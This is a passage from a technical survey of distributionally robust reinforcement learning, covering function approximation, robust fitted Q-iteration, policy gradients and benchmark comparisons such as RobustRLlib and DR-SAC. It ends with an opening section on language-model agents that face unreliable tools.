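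The tabular guarantees cover even the hardest environments, where experience in one state gives no information about any other. Function approximation assumes that states are related, so the bounds can depend on the number of functions the learner chooses from instead of the number of states. The data must then cover the situations that matter. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) requires that, for some constant C, no policy visits a state-action pair in training more than √C times as often as the pair appears in the dataset.

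For some tasks, no dataset can keep C small. Suppose an agent has ten actions and its state records every action it has taken. After 20 steps there are 10²⁰ possible histories, and at least one of them makes up no more than 10⁻²⁰ of the data. At γ = 0.99, a policy that takes the actions in that history spends about 0.8% of its discounted time there, so √C is at least 8 × 10¹⁷.

Even good coverage of the training environment provides no data on states that only the adversary can reach. In Lu and colleagues' two-state example, the agent never sees the bad state, so it cannot learn how to leave it. A network will still produce values for such states by extrapolating from others, but no training data can correct those values. *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the argument to multi-agent games.

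### How approximation can undo the contraction

Robust value iteration converges because each pass shrinks the largest difference between corresponding entries of any two value tables. A network or a weighted sum of features usually cannot represent the result of a pass exactly, so the learner stores the closest function it can represent, typically the least-squares fit. This projection can widen the largest difference again.

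In a process with two states, one action and no rewards, both true values are 0. Suppose both states are equally likely to come next, regardless of the current state, and the learner represents their values as w and 2w, where w is its only adjustable number. In ordinary learning at γ = 0.99, the target in both states is 0.99 × 1.5w, and each least-squares fit multiplies w by 0.89, so any initial error dies out.

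If we add a TV uncertainty set of radius 0.3 and an early error has made w negative, the second state has the lower estimated value, so the adversary raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.8. The target becomes 0.99 × 1.8w, and each fit multiplies w by 1.07. After fifty passes, w has gone from −1 to about −28. Robust learning therefore diverges, even though the features can represent the true values exactly and ordinary learning converges.

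Tamar, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning*, found a condition that prevents this. Their method, robust projected value iteration, evaluates a policy by alternating a robust Bellman update with a projection onto linear features. It converges if some β below 1 satisfies

γ P(s′ | s, π(s)) ≤ β P̂(s′ | s, π(s))

for every kernel P in the set and every pair of states, where P̂ gives the transition probabilities in the data. If the data come from the nominal kernel, the adversary can therefore raise a probability by a factor of less than 1/γ. At γ = 0.99, a failure rate of 2% can rise only to about 2.02%.

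The condition does not apply to transitions that end the task. The value after the end is always zero, so these transitions carry no error back into the estimates. The customer-service agent's live query can therefore fail much more often without breaking the condition if a locked session ends the task, but not if the agent goes on to a recovery step. The condition is stricter than some problems need. The example above diverges only for radii above about 0.18, but the condition already fails at about 0.005. However, Tamar and colleagues show that breaking it in a single state can cause divergence, even if the learner does not approximate that state's value.

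They also identify two cases where convergence is easier to guarantee. In optimal stopping problems, where the agent decides only when to stop, it is enough to check the condition for the policy that never stops. And if the approximator only averages stored values, as nearest-neighbour methods do, the projection never widens the largest gap between two value estimates, so the iteration always converges. Neural networks lack this property. *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (2017), which gave robust versions of several standard algorithms, noted that even without robustness, projected methods were known to converge only for linear approximators.

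Mandal and colleagues avoid the condition. Their χ² algorithm holds the target values fixed during each fit, so they can use the contraction of the exact robust Bellman equation in their proof and treat each imperfect fit as an error. If each fit is off by at most E, the final values are off by at most E/(1−γ), plus errors from sampling and from the dual variables.

This guarantee holds for every discount factor, but its error bound grows with E, which can be large. A χ² set of radius 0.36 contains the same worst row as in the two-state example. Mandal and colleagues clip values to the possible range, here −100 to 100, which keeps the estimates bounded. The estimates can still settle at about −54 and −100, although both true values are 0. The theorem still holds because E is at least 35 here, so the error bound is at least 3,500.

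So the function class must be able to represent the final answer and, at least approximately, the result of applying the robust Bellman update to any function in the class. Theorists call this second property completeness. Enlarging a network does not always improve completeness, because the larger network also has more functions whose updates it must represent.

Robustness also makes the functions to be learned more complicated. Suppose a robot's next position is x + u or x − u with equal probability, where u depends on how slippery the ground is, and the value of a position is x. The expected next value under the nominal model is x, so the learner needs only position as a feature. The worst-case expectation over a χ² set of radius σ below 1 is x − u√σ, so the learner also needs a feature for slipperiness. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) likewise warn in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning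 with General Function Approximation* that robust values may have no low-dimensional approximation even when nominal values do.

### Linear and Gaussian-process models

One way to guarantee completeness is to assume that the environment has a suitable structure. In a linear MDP, every row of the nominal kernel is a mixture of d unknown distributions, which I will write as factors μ₁ to μ_d, with known weights φ:

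P⁰(s′ | s, a) = Σ_i φ_i(s, a) μ_i(s′)

The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. For example, a query to the live database might be 90% "quiet server" and 10% "busy server". In a d-rectangular uncertainty set, the adversary changes each factor within its own TV ball and keeps the weights fixed. The worst-case expectation for any action is the weighted sum of the worst-case expectations for the d factors, so the learner solves d dual problems instead of SA. If rewards are also linear in the weights, the robust Q-function is too, and there is no projection error.

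Gu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation*, use this structure in an online algorithm called DR-RPO. They also assume a fail state, which earns nothing and which the agent can never leave, so that the lowest value is known to be 0. For episodes of H steps, the average shortfall after K episodes is of order

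d²H² / (α√K)

The constant α is the minimum amount that any policy explores any direction of the feature space. Requiring α to be positive is a strong requirement, because a customer-service agent that always reads the backup never learns about the live query, which would make α zero. At best α is about 1/d, which makes the bound d³H²/√K, a factor of d above the rate that Gu and colleagues quote.

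Because the weights are fixed, the uncertainty set also cannot describe some shifts naturally. If the server becomes busy half the time instead of a tenth of the time, only the true weights change. The set can include this shift only by distorting the factors, for example by making the quiet server behave like a busy one.

For physical systems, smoothness is often a more natural assumption than linearity. Ramesh, Sessa and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Large State Spaces*, assume that the next state is f(s, a) plus Gaussian noise, where f is an unknown smooth function. They learn f with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and its uncertainty at every point. At each step, the algorithm queries a generative sampler for a transition where the model's uncertainty is highest. It needed only 60 such queries to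 model a pendulum and 2,000 for a two-joint robot arm.

The sample bounds replace S and A with the information gain, which measures how much n observations can reveal about f. For one common type of smooth function, it grows roughly as (log n)^(p+1), where p is the number of state and action dimensions. With p = 10 and n = 10,000, this is about 4 × 10¹⁰, far more than the number of samples, so the guarantee is useful only in low dimensions. The KL bound also grows exponentially in 1/(1−γ). Later tabular proofs removed a similar factor, so this one may be avoidable too.

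Gaussian noise suits a robot arm better than a database query, which either succeeds or locks the session. The noise level also determines how much a KL set covers. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm, a KL set of radius 0.5 allows the average next position to move by up to 1 cm. If the standard deviation is 0.1 mm, the same radius allows only 0.1 mm. An accurate simulator with little noise therefore gives the agent almost no protection against a systematic error. Ramesh and colleagues learn only the dynamics this way. They then use robust fitted Q-iteration to find a robust policy for the learned model, and that method has its own assumptions.

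### Learning the dual variable as a function

Robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), the algorithm of Panaganti and colleagues, works with a fixed dataset and general function classes. A table can store a separate dual variable η for each state-action pair, but an agent that rarely sees the same state twice has no data from which to estimate each one. RFQI trains a second function, g(s, a), to predict η. For a TV set of radius σ, each iteration has three steps:

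1. Freeze the current Q-function and calculate V(s′) = max_a′ Q(s′, a′) for every next state in the data.
2. Choose g to maximise the average of min{V(s′), g(s, a)} − σg(s, a) over the dataset.
3. Fit a new Q-function by least squares to the targets r(s, a) + γ[min{V(s′), g(s, a)} − σg(s, a)].

The formula assumes a fail state, so V_min is zero. If g can take any value at any state-action pair, maximising the average also maximises every term in it, so a single maximisation can replace the separate searches. The best g(s, a) is the threshold that the next state's value exceeds with probability σ, so the second step is a form of quantile regression.

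In the three-outcome example (values 10, 6 and 0, nominal probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1), the best prediction for g at σ = 0.1 is 10. The targets for the three outcomes, before adding the reward and discounting, are then 9, 5 and −1, which average 7.2, the correct worst case. Predicting 12 lowers the average to 7.0, and predicting 8 lowers it to 6.0. Errors in g therefore make the agent too cautious, provided g does not depend on the sampled next state.

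The guarantee needs good coverage, a fail state, approximate completeness, and a function class that contains a nearly optimal g for every Q-function the algorithm might use. Under these conditions, after enough iterations, the shortfall in robust value is at most

√C ( √(6ε_c) + γε_dual ) / (1−γ)² + [ 16 / (σ(1−γ)³) ] √( 18 C log(2|F||G|/δ) / N )

Here ε_c and ε_dual are the errors from incomplete function classes, |F| and |G| are the numbers of functions in each class, N is the size of the dataset, and δ sets the probability of failure. The number of states does not appear in the bound. But at γ = 0.99 and C = 1, an average dual error of 0.001 can lower the value by about 10, and collecting more data does not reduce this loss.

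The last term is also large for networks. Two networks, each with a million 32-bit parameters, have a combined log-size of about 4.4 × 10⁷. At γ = 0.9 and σ = 0.1, reducing this term to 1 takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ transitions, even with perfect coverage. In practice networks learn from far fewer transitions, so the theorem does not explain why RFQI works when it does.

*Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data* extends the idea by learning a dual function for the penalised form with general f-divergences. Ghosh and colleagues removed the need for an existing dataset. Their online algorithm keeps every Q-function that fits the data well enough, follows the most optimistic one, and uses the new episode to rule out others. Its bound depends on the robust Bellman-Eluder dimension, roughly the number of times a new policy can reveal an error that earlier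 data did not. Ghosh and colleagues bound this number for tables and linear models, but not for deep networks, and searching through every network that fits the data is not feasible.

The bound itself also cannot hold for every MDP. For a table and a χ² set, it becomes H⁵(1+√σ)²S²A²/ε² samples, with no term for how rarely training visits a state. In the 60-state chain, this gives about 10¹¹ episodes, far too few to reach the fork. The χ² bound for ORVIT likewise cannot hold for every MDP.

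### Networks that fit all their training data

Problems with combining worst-case objectives and large networks appeared early in supervised learning research. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divided examples into groups and trained classifiers to minimise the average loss on the group where it was highest. In one of their datasets, Waterbirds, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land, so a network could do well on average by relying on the background.

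A network that fits every training example has zero training loss in every group, so it minimises both the average and the worst-case objective. The worst-case objective then does not favour solutions that work better on new examples from the rare group. The table shows each network's test accuracy, in per cent, on the group where it did worst. The CelebA task is to identify hair colour in photographs of faces, and the MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

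| Dataset | Average objective, full training | Worst-case objective, full training | Average objective, stopped early | Worst-case objective, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Stopping early kept the networks from fitting every training example, so they had to accept higher loss on some groups to lower it on others, and the choice of objective began to affect the result. A strong penalty on large weights had a similar effect on the two image tasks but did not help on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that the worst-case objective brings no improvement without such regularisation, but their own Waterbirds result shows a gain of 17 points without it. Such a gain is possible because training on two objectives can produce different networks even when the objectives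 share the same minimum.

The argument also applies to an agent trained on a fixed collection of environments. If the agent earns the maximum reward in all of them, its average and worst-case returns are equal, and training for the worst one adds nothing. In a robust MDP, the adversary instead changes how often each outcome occurs, and an outcome such as a locked session is still worse than an answer however well the network fits the data. The nominal and worst-case expectations therefore differ whenever the adversary can make a worse outcome more likely, even if the fit is perfect.

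Memorisation can still remove the robustness from RFQI, through the dual function. Suppose every state-action pair appears only once in the dataset and g is flexible enough to fit each one separately. The best g(s, a) is then simply V(s′), the value of the one next state observed, and the target becomes

r(s, a) + γ(1−σ) V(s′)

This is the ordinary Q-learning target with a smaller discount factor. In the three-outcome example it averages 0.9 × 8.2 = 7.38 instead of 7.2. The difference can change the agent's choice. An action that always leads to a state worth 8.1 has a true worst case of 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, so a robust agent prefers it to the three-outcome action, but an agent with a memorised dual function makes the opposite choice.

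Testing the memorised g on new next states for the same pairs would reveal the problem, because the average falls from 7.38 to 6.00. A simulator that can repeat a state and action can supply these new next states. With a fixed dataset, the learner can hold back some transitions and check whether g predicts well for similar states. Early stopping should help, as it does in supervised learning, because it forces g to average over similar states. The RFQI theorem does not protect against memorisation, because a class flexible enough to memorise N values has a log-size that grows at least in proportion to N, so the last term of the bound does not shrink as N grows.

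### Robust policy gradients

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly, in the direction that raises its value. Where the robust value is differentiable, its gradient equals the ordinary policy gradient under the worst-case kernel for the current policy. Even in the tabular case, the value is not a concave function of the policy, so concavity cannot rule out gradient ascent stopping at a poor local optimum.

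With a tabular policy and an s-rectangular uncertainty set, every local optimum of the robust value is a global optimum. If a policy is not optimal, then by the robust Bellman equation there is a state where different action probabilities have a better worst case. Because the set is rectangular, changing to those probabilities improves the policy against every kernel that is currently worst for it. A small step towards them therefore raises the robust value, so the policy was not a local optimum.

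This argument depends on exact knowledge of the worst case, a starting distribution that gives every state some probability, and a policy whose action probabilities can change separately in each state. If a state is never visited, changing the policy there does not affect the value, so the gradient gives no signal for that state. With a million equally likely starting states, the signal from any one of them can be as weak as one part in a million.

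A neural policy breaks the last requirement because it uses the same parameters across states. Suppose a task needs two lookups from the same database, either live or backup. Two live lookups earn 1, two backup lookups earn 0.8, and a mixture earns 0. If the policy has a single parameter θ, the probability of choosing the live database each time, its value is θ² + 0.8(1−θ)². Gradient ascent from any θ below 0.44 ends at θ = 0, with a value of 0.8 instead of 1. A tabular policy would avoid this outcome because it could learn separately what to do after a live lookup. Real networks have many more parameters and may also avoid it, but the tabular proof does not guarantee that they will.

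For fixed values, the adversary's search for the worst row is a convex problem, and its dual objective is concave in η. When a network g predicts η, the objective is generally no longer concave in the network's weights, so training may stop before it finds the best η. This makes the agent too cautious if g does not memorise its samples. If a network instead picks the kernel directly, a poorly trained one picks a kernel that is not the worst, so the agent's robust value is overestimated.

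Some actor-critic methods, which use one function to represent the policy and another to estimate its value, have guarantees. Mandal and colleagues describe a method by Zhou and coauthors that has a finite-time bound on the policy's robust performance and some theory for general function classes. The method uses specially designed uncertainty sets and a simulator. For one type of set, a sufficient condition limits the radius to a multiple of (1−γ)/γ, where (1−γ)/γ is about 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The policy guarantee also requires a condition like that of Tamar and colleagues, which standard f-divergence sets do not always satisfy. An earlier method by Wang and Zou, for contamination sets, only evaluates a given policy and is guaranteed to converge to a stationary point.

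### What regularising the policy can add

Keeping a policy random, or close to a trusted one, gives a limited form of robustness without any uncertainty set. Suppose the agent maximises its expected value minus κ KL(π, π_ref), where π_ref is a reference policy and κ sets the strength of the penalty. With a uniform reference, this is the same as rewarding entropy, or randomness. The best policy then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to

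π_ref(a | s) exp( Q(s, a)/κ )

Now let the value of each action a fall by some amount Δ(a) after training. A standard inequality for KL divergence gives, for a single decision,

value after the change ≥ regularised value before it − κ log Σ_a π_ref(a) exp( Δ(a)/κ )

For the customer-service agent, the live query is worth 0.882 in training and the backup 0.72. With a uniform reference and κ = 0.3, the agent queries the live database 63% of the time. When the success rate drops to 70%, the live query is worth 0.63. The inequality guarantees an average of at least 0.660, and the agent gets 0.663. That is better than always using the live database, but worse than the 0.72 from always using the backup.

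The agent gains by spreading its choices, and it has no information about which action is fragile. If the backup had deteriorated instead, the same policy would have sent more than a third of its queries there. The losses also add up over many steps.

DR-RPO combines this penalty with an uncertainty set, and a test by Gu and colleagues offers some evidence on what each contributes. In a simulated MDP with five states, DR-RPO was about as robust as a similar method without the policy penalty, and sometimes slightly more so. Policy optimisation methods with a uniform reference policy but no uncertainty set did worse, especially under large shifts. Most of the robustness in this small test therefore came from the uncertainty set. The penalty has a separate practical use in large or continuous action spaces, where finding the single best action can take too much computation and sampling from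 a smooth policy is easier.

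## How deep robust methods perform in tests

Deep robust methods lack most of the guarantees available for tabular methods, so the evidence for them comes from experiments. Most of these methods replace the worst case over a stated uncertainty set with something that a network can learn or a simulator can sample.

### Substitutes for the exact worst case

Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL), which Pinto and coauthors introduced in 2017, alternates between training the agent and training a second network as its adversary. On a simulated robot, the adversary pushes the body with forces up to a fixed limit, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. If the adversary always found the most damaging push, RARL would solve a robust MDP whose uncertainty set contains the kernels that such pushes can produce. A poorly trained adversary misses some damaging pushes, which makes the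 agent look more robust than it is.

A strong adversary can also stop the agent from learning anything. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) weakened the adversary on some tasks in *RobustRLlib*, a library and benchmark of robust methods. In one version of RARL for a driving game, the adversary started only after 300,000 steps, learned a fifth as often as the agent, and applied no force half the time.

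In domain randomisation, the simulator draws physical parameters such as gravity or friction at random from fixed ranges at the start of each episode, with no adversary choosing them, and the agent maximises its average return over those draws. Suppose the customer-service agent's simulator draws the live query's success rate uniformly between 70% and 98%. The average is 84%, so the live query is worth 0.9 × 0.84 ≈ 0.76, more than the backup's 0.72, and the agent keeps using the live database. An agent trained for the worst rate in the same range values the live query at 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and switches to the backup.

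Domain randomisation also keeps each draw of the parameters fixed for a whole episode, whereas a rectangular adversary could change gravity at every step. This avoids some of the pessimism of rectangular sets and lets a policy with memory infer the parameters from the start of the episode.

RAMBO, by Rigter and coauthors, is for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. It trains a group of networks to predict the next state, then trains the agent on short sequences of predicted transitions. It also adjusts the networks adversarially to lower the agent's value, while a second term penalises them for fitting the data badly. This resembles the penalised form, but with a penalty on poor fit instead of divergence. The strength of the adversary depends on the weights of the two terms. In their tests on the walking task Walker2d, Chen, Hu and colleagues set the adversary's weight to zero, so they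 ran RAMBO without an adversary there.

RFQI, the offline algorithm of Panaganti and colleagues, is closest to the robust Bellman equation because it trains its Q-function on worst-case targets over a total-variation uncertainty set. RARL, RAMBO and RFQI all approximate a worst case, each over a different set, while domain randomisation optimises an average.

### The design of RobustRLlib

Researchers have usually tested each of these methods on its own tasks and its own kind of shift. *Robust Gymnasium*, a 2025 benchmark, describes the evaluations as "distinct, one-off environments". An earlier benchmark, *RRLS* (2024), provides six control tasks with two types of uncertainty set. Chen, Hu and colleagues count four robust algorithms evaluated in each of these two benchmarks. RobustRLlib, from October 2026, tests 17 robust algorithms and six standard ones under 273 perturbation configurations,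 each of which is one specific change, such as 20% more gravity on one task.

The main comparison tests 14 of the robust algorithms and all six standard ones across 220 configurations. Half of the configurations are for online learning and half are for learning from fixed datasets. The tasks include simulated walking, moving a robot arm, opening a door, steering through a maze, driving, and landing a spacecraft. Most configurations change one physical parameter, and Chen, Hu and colleagues sort them into four levels by distance from the training environment. For the three walking and running tasks, the mildest level multiplies gravity, body shape or motor strength by 0.9 or 1.1, and the most severe by 0.6 or 1.4.

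They train each policy, freeze it, and then apply the shift. Each algorithm has five training runs with different random seeds, and each resulting policy plays 20 episodes per configuration. To compare tasks with different rewards, they convert the average return R to a score:

100 × (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R_min and R_max are reference returns, usually those of a random policy and an expert policy. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, they are about −20 and 3,234, so a return of 1,607 scores 50.

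### What robust training added

Robust methods scored higher than standard ones on average at every level of shift. Their lead was 10.3 points at the mildest level and smallest at the most severe, where it was 5.1 points. Both groups' scores fell as the shifts grew.

That lead reflects both robust training and the quality of the base algorithm, so Chen, Hu and colleagues also compare each method with its own base algorithm where possible. The table shows both gains in points, with 95% intervals.

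| Kind of method | Gain over own base algorithm | Gain over average of standard algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 (7.2 to 11.8) |
| Online, changed simulator (RARL, domain randomisation) | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 (7.3 to 11.8) |
| Offline, changed learning rule (includes RFQI) | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 (1.3 to 4.4) |
| Offline, changed data (includes RAMBO) | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 (4.2 to 11.1) |
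| Offline, generative model of future states | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 (7.9 to 11.7) |

The three generative methods, for example, lead the last column, but they all build on implicit Q-learning (IQL), a standard offline algorithm that already scores about 7.3 points above the standard average. Robust training added 2.5 points to IQL's score, and the interval for that gain includes zero. Chen, Hu and colleagues suggest that fixed datasets limit what offline methods can gain, because the data may not cover the tested shifts and the algorithms already learn cautiously.

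The middle column covers only ten of the 14 methods because the other four, including RAMBO and RFQI, have no matching base algorithm. The other figures still imply RAMBO's result. RAMBO shares its row with one IQL-based method, which scored 0.1 below IQL, so RAMBO must have scored about 8 points above the standard average, which is less than one point above IQL.

Longer training may also explain some of the 5.5-point online gain. Two of the three methods in the first row are versions of ATLA, which trains an adversary to distort the agent's observations. Their agents trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for PPO, their base algorithm. Chen, Hu and colleagues kept these budgets to match the original ATLA experiments, which makes the results comparable with earlier ones.

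### Methods and the shifts they target

A designer would like to choose a method based on the shift it was made to handle. To test whether this works, Chen, Hu and colleagues ran a second comparison on Hopper with 22 settings, once with online methods and once with offline methods. The settings add noise to observations or actions, weaken the motors, push the robot, or delay its signals by a few milliseconds.

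The kind of shift a method is designed for does not reliably predict where it will do well. Among online methods, domain randomisation did best under changed dynamics, as intended, but also under delays, which its simulator never varied. An ATLA variant designed for distorted observations did best on both distorted observations and distorted actions. The best offline method varied with the kind of shift. Rankings also depend on the task and the particular disturbance. Still, methods that model changing dynamics did best under changed dynamics both online and offline.

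Real deployments often change several things at once. Chen, Hu and colleagues tested this on Hopper by combining altered friction, mass and motor strength with pushes, noisy motors and delayed actions, using ranges from an earlier humanoid-robot project. They did something similar for a robot arm that pushes an object. The strongest online and offline robust methods both fell below half of their nominal scores, and the combination did more damage than any of its parts. Of these parts, changed dynamics hurt most in both tasks. The second most harmful was delay for Hopper, which lowered the score by about two thirds, and a moved goal for the arm, which lowered it by a quarter.

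A policy can also earn a high return while failing in a way that the reward does not measure. In a test with a robot arm opening a drawer, a domain-randomised policy matched the 99.6% performance of SPiDR, a method that also penalises unsafe joint positions. But none of the domain-randomised policy's episodes stayed within the limit on joint strain, while 84% of SPiDR's did. An uncertainty set over transition kernels would not fix this, because the worst case is still defined by the stated reward.

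### RFQI against ordinary offline methods

RFQI is the most direct test of the objective in this reference. Its row in the table above has the smallest gain over the standard algorithms in RobustRLlib. That row averages RFQI with RORL and the offline version of ATLA. Offline ATLA scored about 11 points above the standard average (7.3 for IQL plus 3.8), so for the row's average gain to be 2.9, RFQI and RORL must together have averaged about one point below the standard algorithms.

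Chen, Hu and colleagues call RORL their strongest offline robust method. If RORL did at least as well as offline ATLA in the main comparison, RFQI scored at least 13 points below the standard average. Chen, Hu and colleagues reported RFQI's best checkpoint but the other algorithms' last, which gave RFQI an advantage.

Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, compared RFQI with its non-robust counterpart, fitted Q-iteration (FQI), and with three other standard algorithms (soft actor-critic, conservative Q-learning and DDPG). They left RFQI out of the comparison on two of the five tasks, Pendulum and the running robot HalfCheetah, because it did very badly there even when test conditions matched training conditions. FQI also failed on these tasks. Cui and colleagues suspect the data is the cause, because their version of FQI stays close to the actions in the dataset, and they had collected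 the data with partly random actions. The base algorithm may therefore explain these failures better than the worst-case targets do.

On some of the other tasks, RFQI was about as robust as the method that Cui and colleagues propose. Training RFQI took 93 minutes on the pole-balancing task and 238 on the spacecraft-landing task, compared with 7 and 17 for FQI. Most of the extra time went into the network that predicts the dual variable, which needed 1,000 gradient steps per Q-function update. With fewer steps, performance dropped sharply even without a shift.

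### A KL set for an actor-critic method

Distributionally robust soft actor-critic (DR-SAC) uses a KL set. (Chen, Hu and colleagues use the same abbreviation for a different method, SAC with domain randomisation.) A network g predicts the KL multiplier for each state and action. As in tabular Q-learning, estimating the KL worst case requires more than one sampled next state, but a dataset with continuous states almost never contains two transitions from the same state and action. DR-SAC therefore trains a variational autoencoder, a network that generates random outputs resembling its training data, to produce several possible next states for each pair. Like a model-based method, it learns and stores an approximate transition kernel, but it doesn't use the kernel for planning.

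The gains vary widely. On the landing task, when engine power was changed by 20%, DR-SAC had a return of 240, while every other algorithm had a return below 180. When power was reduced by 30%, its return was 9.8 times SAC's. That ratio is hard to interpret because returns on this task can be negative, and a ratio becomes very large when the lower return is close to zero. On Pendulum, DR-SAC did 35% better than SAC when the pendulum's length changed by 20%. On HalfCheetah, its return stayed above 6,300 when the damping of a leg joint varied by up to 50%, while SAC's fell below 5,950, a difference of about 6%.

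Learning g as a function made DR-SAC practical. A version that solved the dual problem separately for every state-action pair was no more robust and took over 50 times as long. DR-SAC needed 4 minutes on the pole-balancing task and 36 on the landing task, about twice as long as SAC and far less time than RFQI.

### Raising the radius during training

A large radius can make learning fail from the start, because every action looks bad to an agent that has not yet learned anything. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, start with a small KL radius and increase it as the agent improves. After each round of training, their rule updates the radius by

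σ ← σ − c [ γλ̄/(1−γ) + 2w(σ − σ_target) ]

Here λ̄ is the average KL multiplier over a batch of recent experience, c is a step size, and w sets how strongly the rule pulls the radius towards its target. The rule uses the multiplier because it measures how fast the worst case deteriorates as the radius grows. In the three-outcome example (values 10, 6 and 0), the best multiplier at radius 0.1 is about 8.5, so raising the radius to 0.11 lowers the worst-case expectation by about 0.085. The factor γ/(1−γ) adds up this loss over the horizon. When the loss is large, the radius grows slowly or shrinks.

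The radius may not reach its target during training, because the two terms balance when the radius is γλ̄/(2w(1−γ)) below the target. A designer who needs protection at a particular radius therefore has to check the final value.

Satheesh and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid) with three base algorithms (PPO, SAC and DDPG). The target radius was 1. They compared it with six alternatives: no robustness, a fixed radius, a radius that rises steadily, a radius drawn at random, and two curriculum methods adapted from other work. After a million training steps, they tested the agents by replacing some actions with random ones, adding noise to the observations, or randomly rescaling the physical parameters, at five levels each. They ran every combination with five seeds and 100 test episodes.

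The table gives some of the average returns under rescaled physics.

| Task and base algorithm | Physics rescaled by up to | No robustness | Fixed radius | Self-paced radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 10% | 1,468 | 1,517 | 2,339 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 50% | 386 | 478 | 935 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 10% | 1,625 | 477 | 2,015 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 50% | 611 | 293 | 636 |
| Walker2d, SAC | 10% | 4,130 | 4,001 | 5,212 |
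| Walker2d, SAC | 50% | 849 | 805 | 1,662 |
| Hopper, PPO | 10% | 1,083 | 529 | 1,280 |
| Hopper, PPO | 50% | 416 | 267 | 474 |

The self-paced method came first or second in 154 of the 180 combinations, and Satheesh and colleagues report an average gain of 24.1% over the next-best method. Training with a fixed radius often did worse than training without robustness. With PPO on Walker2d, a fixed radius reduced the agent's return by more than two thirds under the mildest shift.

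Some of the gain comes from learning the task better rather than from losing less when the physics changes. On Hopper with PPO, the self-paced agent's return at 50% is 37% of its return at 10%, and the ordinary agent's is 38%. On HalfCheetah, the self-paced agent keeps more of its return, 40% compared with 26%. Satheesh and colleagues suggest that the robust objective helps exploration, which would improve performance with or without a shift.

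Average percentage gains also give weight to cases where every method failed. With SAC on Humanoid, under the mildest change in physics, the self-paced agent earned 259 and the ordinary agent 142, an improvement of more than 80%. Both scores are very low compared with the 5,078 that the same self-paced method earned when the test replaced 10% of its actions with random ones.

The study also doesn't compare the curriculum with ordinary domain randomisation, which performed best under changed dynamics in RobustRLlib. Its "domain randomization" baseline randomises the radius but not the physics. With DDPG on Hopper, this random radius beat the self-paced one, earning 1,217 compared with 993 at the mildest level.

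### Shifts outside the uncertainty set

None of these results confirms the guarantee that motivates a robust MDP, because most of the tested shifts lie outside the sets used in training. The physics in most of these simulators is deterministic, so making the pendulum 20% longer, or even 1% longer, moves all of the probability from one next state to a slightly different one. No KL set contains either change, and neither does any TV set with a radius below 1. A Wasserstein set could contain both.

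In a deterministic simulator, these methods therefore behave differently from what their objectives suggest. With a TV set and a lowest value of zero, an exact solution multiplies the discount factor by 1−σ. In RobustRLlib, RFQI used γ = 0.99 and a radius of σ = 0.5 on Hopper, which gives a discount factor of about 0.5 and an effective horizon of two steps. Each step lasts 8 milliseconds, so the agent looks about 16 milliseconds ahead, which is hardly enough to plan how to land after a hop. This short horizon may explain part of RFQI's poor results, though neither comparison tested it.

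With a KL set, the exact robust value in a deterministic simulator equals the ordinary one. DR-SAC can still differ from SAC because its autoencoder generates a spread of next states where the simulator has only one, and the adversary reweights that spread. The agent's caution then depends on the learned model's errors as well as on the radius. In the curriculum method, the exact multiplier would be zero, but a multiplier network that has not reached zero subtracts γλσ from the target, a penalty that varies across states and actions. The measured gains suggest that these side effects sometimes help, but they do not protect against the worst kernel in a chosen set.

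On the walking and running tasks, Chen, Hu and colleagues trained agents with domain randomisation on multipliers between 0.9 and 1.1, so only the mildest of the four test levels fell within the training range. Domain randomisation still led under changed dynamics, which shows that it can generalise beyond that range, at least on these robots.

Even when a shift lies in the set, the policy with the highest average score across test configurations may not have the best worst case. A policy that scores 80, 80, 80 and 20 under four shifts averages 65, so it ranks above a policy that always scores 60 on RobustRLlib's main score, but below it under a robust objective. Averages also hide rare failures within a configuration. If a policy fails in 1% of episodes, a 20-episode test has an 82% chance of containing no failures.

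If an agent scores poorly under one shift, its worst case over any set containing that shift is at least as bad, apart from sampling error. High scores don't show how the agent would perform under untested transition kernels, so testers learn more by searching for damaging shifts than by adding random ones. RobustRLlib includes one such search, which looks for small observation errors that change the agent's action. This search can still miss the worst case, because the largest change in action need not cause the largest loss of reward.

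## Applying the objective to language-model agents

A language-model agent works through a task by writing text, calling tools and reading what comes back. Its tools can fail more often or change their output after training, so it faces deployment shift much as a robot does. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated unreliable tools for seven models on ten sets of customer-service and function-calling tasks. The failures lowered the success rate in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points. To train against such changes with a robust MDP, a designer must first describe them as changes to a transition kernel.

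### States, actions and transitions

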